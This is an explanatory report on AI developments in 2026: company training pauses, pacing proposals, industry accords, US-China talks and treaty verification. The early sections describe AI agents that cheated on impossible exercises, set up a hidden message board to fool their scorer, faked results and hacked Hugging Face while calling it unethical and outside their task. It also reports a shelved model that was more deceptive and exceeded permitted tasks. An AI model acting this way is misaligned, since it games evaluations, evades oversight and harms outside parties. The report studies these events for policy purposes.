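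Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI had accidentally made some of the exercises impossible, and that agents given impossible exercises tended to look for ways to cheat. All the agents fetched software from the same store, and some noticed traces of the others there. One agent used the store to set up a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

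Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate any flag. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that cheated, so they began a much larger effort to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to sacrifice their own runs in experiments that would send back information about the scoring program.

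On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. The next day one of them discovered that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and a few hours later another was running its own code on the company's machines. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead because it would help the other agents' research into cheating. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company didn't name.

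The agents were only trying to pass a test, not to escape or seize power. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked results, but these were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. Worryingly, this narrow goal still led hundreds of agents to organise a crime within three days, without anyone telling them to.

It is less clear that the race was to blame. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The race models would predict this, but executives can also ignore warnings when they have no competitors.

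### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In early August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack, because it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models for that reason.

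On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success. The largest planned run stayed on hold with no announced end, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Outsiders heard about the two-week pause only from OpenAI, and Shepparton News reports that the company didn't answer questions about when the pause began.

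The new monitoring may have reduced OpenAI's training more than the pause did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the monitoring's compute overhead at about 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's training, and compute were the only limit, the company could do about a sixth less training on the same chips. Over a year, that would equal two months of lost training, compared with two weeks for the pause.

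A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls that followed: frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI still launched a series of products during the pause, including a new personal assistant, at its annual developer event on September 29.

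OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. Shelving it was more expensive than a short pause, since OpenAI had already paid to develop it. The decision was also easier to check, because customers could see that the model never came out, though they couldn't see the test results. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship model for only weeks.

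Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had also paused some of its work by September 1, after its own models took unauthorised actions during security tests. In one case an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it open to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already resumed most of the work under new safeguards, and that neither company was stopping. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, so customers could still get a better model that autumn.

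Both companies had endorsed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* within hours of its publication. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the pauses. The accidents explain the pauses at least as well, since a company whose agents have just broken into another company has strong reasons to stop and fix its security, with or without the letter. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving yourself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which might take longer than a delay fixed in advance. The same article lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, so the company had lost some of the people who led its safety work just as that work was growing.

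### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to think that slowing AI down made little sense. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive, manipulate or hack to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. He changed his position in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been greatly speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

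The essay proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work. With their governments' help, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

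The outsiders in the first step are "embedded evaluators". They would have roughly the same access as employees, and would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. The idea comes from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Without something like this, rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to go slowly, because they can't check whether it has really paused.

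The Hugging Face investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot, but that a company can easily limit what they examine and publish. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment, and received more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. This was enough to establish what the agents did and why. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage or the plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed every removal important to their conclusions.

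Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the investigation did not cover this either. A fuller inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Evaluators already inside the company could start sooner, and might have heard about the message boards in May.

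In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that AI evaluators would stay independent. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply to the company they were meant to watch. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

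These objections are mostly about who appoints the evaluators, and a government could meet many of them by making access compulsory and paying the evaluators from a levy on the industry. METR refuses payment from OpenAI, which already addresses part of the money problem. The larger problem is that a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree on a pace

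Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. An American company can legally decide on its own to delay a product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs leave customers with less choice, much as airlines would if they agreed to run fewer flights. Courts often treat agreements to restrict output as illegal, and they may not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

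AI companies could probably agree on common tests with less legal risk than on a common timetable, because each company could still meet a shared standard as fast as it can. An agreed limit on the rate of progress would protect every company from being overtaken, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could set the pace itself, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal.

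The kind of restraint that is clearly legal for companies, slowing down alone, is also the kind that puts them at the greatest disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's own argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The company proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before continuing. It also decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, which would give others a rough measure of how fast it was progressing. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how to pass the check.

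### The White House Accord

President Trump preferred voluntary controls. On September 29 the heads of American AI companies met him at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

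The argument for this approach is that companies understand their own systems, can change their practices faster than Congress can change the law, and won't fall behind China while they wait for a regulator. Trump had promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks thought the accord showed the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord got six competitors to endorse outside evaluation on one day, less than three weeks after Amodei proposed it.

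The accord covers how companies check their AI but doesn't set a pace for building it. A company that broke its word would risk embarrassment and perhaps new regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, and the accord's text refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". OpenAI doesn't think companies can do this alone either, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for combining joint action by laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. So the administration was relying on self-regulation more than Anthropic and OpenAI were.

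### What a six-week delay achieves

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic said that no accident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

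To slow recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a law that would require waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The law would also require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models.

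Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, whose timelines appeared in the first section, forecast a much shorter delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much later various capabilities would arrive. The table gives the median results.

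| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
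| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The training delay has such a small effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff still have their existing models and can use the time to prepare a better run. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days loses about two and a half days of progress (42 × 0.06). This is a simplified illustration, not the group's own calculation. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new model. Each one starts helping with research late, which delays its successor.

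These estimates depend on a model that had badly underestimated how fast AI research would accelerate, as the first section described. Lifland also thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods are generous because they assume that the waits apply throughout the rapid acceleration ahead, and the longer waits would require a law by January 2027. The order of the results is probably more reliable than the numbers, so the less publicised 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay.

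Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A company that starts its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only three days. The pause could therefore be expensive for Anthropic without making the world much safer. It does give the company time to secure the model's weights, which would be useful even if the pause didn't postpone dangerous AI at all.

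A unilateral delay is also limited by the size of the leader's lead. If a rival is one month behind, the leader can postpone the world's first dangerous system by at most a month, however long it stops, because the rival will then build it instead. If every American company paused together, the limit would be their lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, even a coordinated American pause would probably be too short for that research unless something slowed China down, which is partly why he wants to keep export controls.

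Nobody outside Anthropic could easily confirm the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished some pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose such a trick, since Amodei had described the pause so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish what they found.

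### Whether the industry can govern itself

Amodei thinks Anthropic can improve the whole industry by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join the company because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

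Embedded evaluation is the best example from 2026 of a race to the top on safety, because Anthropic adopted it first and the accord soon recommended something similar to everyone. But cheap practices are the easiest to copy, and hosting a few outside evaluators costs far less than not using thousands of chips for their most important task for six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that if Anthropic stays in front to set an example, it encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He thinks even the "top" of this race is far below what safety requires.

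Another comment under StanislavKrym's post explains why Anthropic doesn't stop altogether. If the company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well when it leads, and only a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping on its own makes the world more dangerous. But every developer can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. If OpenAI also puts the chance at 80% for itself and 60% for others, both companies keep going, although both might prefer that everyone slow down.

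Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions matter more to him. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them if they get in its way, and that it could have delayed its stock market listing if it was so worried about its own technology. He would rather have governments enforce rules that the industry didn't write. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, could do more to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

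This criticism is strongest on enforcement. A rule can be good even if it benefits Anthropic, and the second essay proposes some that the company might come to regret, including stronger state laws and a government power to block its models. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the postponement didn't do much to reduce the pressure for growth.

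Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety went further than Karpf. On November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, it organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. By the organisers' own count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #86*, November 2026).

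The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do. Their charge of inconsistency is fair, though Amodei thinks someone will build this technology whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic's February decision to withdraw its promise to pause is harder to defend. Such a promise is useful to rivals and the public only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before anything had tested it. The training delay Anthropic announced 12 days after the statement partly answers the critics, but it is another voluntary decision that the company can reverse.

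The AI Futures Project's main objection is that Amodei's plan isn't nearly ambitious enough. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. Lifland thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, rather than a year or two. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown (the next section covers such agreements). If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

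Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If a year of work on today's models would solve most of the problem, Amodei's approach might be enough, provided the companies actually did that work. If it takes a decade, a wait of 14 or 90 days is far too short. Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposed legislation in either case and describes the essay as "a step in the right direction".

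### Whether competitors cut corners in response

There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic relaxed its safeguards because the other had paused. In that respect, the events of 2026 look more like the later race models, in which a firm may slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, than like the 2013 model, which has a single round of choices.

That comparison is too generous to the companies, because they also had similar accidents within weeks of each other and may have slowed down for that reason, without cooperating. The November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since Amodei says it followed no incident. But Anthropic announced it only days before December, too late to show how rivals would respond.

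The months before the accidents fit the pessimistic prediction better. OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition increased, its executives had reportedly dismissed warnings, and Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. On this reading, competition gradually weakened precautions until something went wrong, and the companies then restored some of them. Restoring precautions after an accident worked for self-driving cars, but a more capable group of agents might do damage that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

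The industry may also be less restrained than public evidence suggests, because companies announce their pauses but don't disclose the tests they skip. OpenAI's agents had been using forbidden message boards for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders knew nothing about it. A rival that responded to Anthropic's delay by shortening its own safety checks would be unlikely to disclose that publicly.

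None of these pauses put a company far behind a competitor. Anthropic could face a harder choice in January, when it has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. If they aren't, it will have to extend the delay while paying for its chips and answering to new shareholders, and OpenAI may already be training its next model.

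## International agreements to restrain AI development

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies could catch up. An agreement between governments could bind them all. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds. Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements, including a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The success of a strict treaty would depend largely on whether each side could check that the other was obeying it.

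### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 they discussed the subject in their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to meet again on AI by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it artificial intelligence.

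The US-China incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American test, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. A quick warning could stop China from retaliating. But Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House didn't define what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has explained who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about its agents' forbidden message boards before the Hugging Face attack.

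Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because officials could dispute which operations are "major" and what counts as human involvement.

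Neither government seems to have announced a separate round of the dialogue in November or said that the incident channel is working. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

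None of this commits either country to slow down, and the US government has said clearly that it doesn't want to. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggests that the two countries may build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. There is some precedent for starting small. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 didn't remove any missiles, but a treaty restricting nuclear tests followed within two months.

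Britain has proposed a broader set of principles. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on the pace of AI development. Britain plans to seek support for the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so Burnham may have to choose between weakening the text and going without an American signature. Disclosure of incidents looks like the most promising part, since the United States and China have already accepted it in principle.

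### A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and gives the reasons for each part. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt, and that people who worry more about war or unemployment could support one too.

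The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The two countries would try to bring in nearly every other country, using sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues think this broad membership is essential because a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused.

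The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. If each does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its maximum, 16 of them do 8 × 10¹⁵. The table shows how long they would take to reach each limit.

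| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 2 weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 2 weeks to 4 years |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 4 years |

A small company could legally own enough chips to experiment, but would need years to secretly exceed the upper limit on training compute. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit, so nobody could legally train a model with that much compute again. People could keep using existing AI.

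A limit on computation would gradually stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could then train it in two weeks. Some advances also come suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress on its own.

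The draft therefore bans research into more capable general AI, along with research that would make the treaty harder to enforce. Work on particular applications, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and monitor them through ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done banned research.

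Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt their AI projects. Such action could include the kind of sabotage discussed in an earlier section, but under a treaty everyone would know beforehand what might provoke it. The halt would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on which methods worked.

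Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would lose the benefits of better AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspectors might leak secrets, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

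Their plan is to stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, they say, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings about Anthropic, described in the first section, suggest that AI may have reached this point since the plan was written. If so, a treaty signed now would have to restrict some models that companies already use, or accept that those models would help anyone who broke the research ban.

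### How inspectors could check

Governments would first have to find the chips. New ones are relatively easy to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. Older chips are harder to track, and Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find them.

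Even records that account for 99% of a country's chips might not be enough. If the country had 5 million chips as fast as an H100, the missing 50,000 could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours, though someone would first have to collect them in one place. This is why Scher and colleagues stress the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total. Counting could also become harder if China makes more of its own chips, because American inspectors can see Nvidia's sales records but would need China's permission to see a Chinese factory's. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own supply.

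Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips in each data centre were doing. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because a site with 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuous physical access at first. They might tell training from ordinary use by measuring the traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer's question requires only a small group. The treaty could limit the connections between groups, so that a site could serve customers but not train a large model.

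Reinforcement learning makes this distinction harder to draw. In that stage of training, a model spends most of its time producing answers, as it does for customers, and the chips share updates less often. A company could disguise some training as heavy customer traffic.

For a permitted training run, inspectors would also want proof that the company did what it declared. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this. While a model trains, its chips occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights. The company keeps the full record of the run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model. Inspectors later pick some stretches of the run at random and repeat them. If the declared data and code turn one saved copy into the next, and the copies match the fingerprints, the company probably trained the model as declared.

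This doesn't require repeating much of the training. Suppose the record contains 10,000 stretches and the company has falsified 5% of them. Checking 60 at random would catch at least one false stretch with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

and would take only 0.6% of the original computation. The method does nothing about chips that the inspectors don't know about, though, so it depends on the first step having gone well.

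### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the company's code, data and model, all of which a foreign spy would want to steal. A country has to show inspectors enough to prove that it is obeying the treaty, but the more it shows them, the more secrets it may lose. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe consider this tradeoff the central difficulty of arms control for technologies with both military and civilian uses.

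One possible solution is to run the check on a sealed computer that reports only whether the company passed. Both governments would have to trust the computer, but each might suspect the other of tampering with its chips. Scher and colleagues say that methods for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage, and that somebody could probably get around them if inspectors didn't know where the chips were.

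Nuclear inspectors solved a simpler version of the problem of telling banned AI training from permitted uses of the same chips. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a very similar lower stage. From 1990, American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk could X-ray part of a missile inside its container, which was enough to identify its type without learning much about its design. But the two missiles differed in size and a software change could not turn one into the other, whereas the same AI chips can switch within hours from training a banned model to recommending films.

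### Separating military from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe have proposed an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. For example, armies might have to run their models on separate, marked hardware. Inspectors could then examine the military systems without examining those used by hospitals, banks and film websites.

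A cartel would cost much less than MIRI's treaty, since companies could keep improving their products, and it might be easier to negotiate. It would also fit the principle that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen, because checking that humans control military AI requires knowing which AI is military. Diplomats have struggled to separate military from civilian technology before. At the disarmament conference that began in Geneva in 1932, attempts to abolish bombers ran into the problem that an air force might convert airliners into bombers. An army could take over a company's model for finding flaws in computer networks much more easily than an air force could convert an airliner.

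The two proposals also address different dangers. Separating military from civilian AI would help a good deal against a surprise attack or an arms race between armies, but it would do little to prevent loss of control. A commercial laboratory could build a dangerous superintelligence without selling anything to an army. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from a civilian company's test.

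Lifland's plan for the AI Futures Project, described in the previous section, is closer to MIRI's, but the United States would pause on its own first and then negotiate with China. Under the MIRI agreement, designed by Scher and colleagues, every country accepts the same restrictions and checks that the others comply.

Pausing first could show that the United States was serious, which talks alone may not do while its officials promise to win the race. But if China really could catch up in about six months, the United States would have to complete one of the most complicated negotiations in history within that time or lose its lead. A shorter pause with a public end date would carry less risk, but China might see it as little different from a company's training delay, which barely sets the leader back.

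### What nuclear history can and can't teach

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous new technology under international control. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onward. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

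The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. It also objected to losing its veto, and its leaders didn't want foreigners inspecting the country. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet cooperation, so it went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

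The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its research and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was making them. An AI treaty would face a similar problem, because the United States would still have better models and far more chips when the treaty took effect. Lifland's plan reverses Baruch's order by having the leader stop first, which is easier with AI than it was with bombs because a paused laboratory can start again.

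Later agreements succeeded because they were narrower. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered only two or three. A 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. More recently, Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks in November despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade.

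On this pattern, an AI agreement should begin with whatever is easiest to observe from outside, and the largest data centres are the obvious choice. Chips are comparable to enriched uranium up to a point, since both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, and a project needs them in large quantities.

AI chips are harder to restrict than enriched uranium because they have far more harmless uses. A finished model is also easier to spread than a bomb, since someone can copy it onto a hard drive in minutes and send it anywhere. Most importantly, the same chip can train a more capable model each year as algorithms improve, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium is no more explosive than it was in 1945. A limit on computation therefore has to keep falling unless research stops, while a nuclear limit can stay the same for decades.

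The record on banning research is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. Western governments began to understand its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. This weakens the argument that a treaty could monitor AI researchers because there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. However, an insider did expose the Soviet programme, and MIRI's draft would give insiders more protection and inspectors far more access.

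Leaders who tried to control nuclear weapons in 1946 also had proof of the danger, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and many officials doubt that one is possible. A government that isn't convinced of the danger has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres, however good the inspection methods are.

### Whether a country could cheat

Some countries would probably cheat on a treaty to restrain AI development, as its critics expect. Inspectors would have to discover a serious violation early enough for other countries to stop it, but they wouldn't have to prevent every violation.

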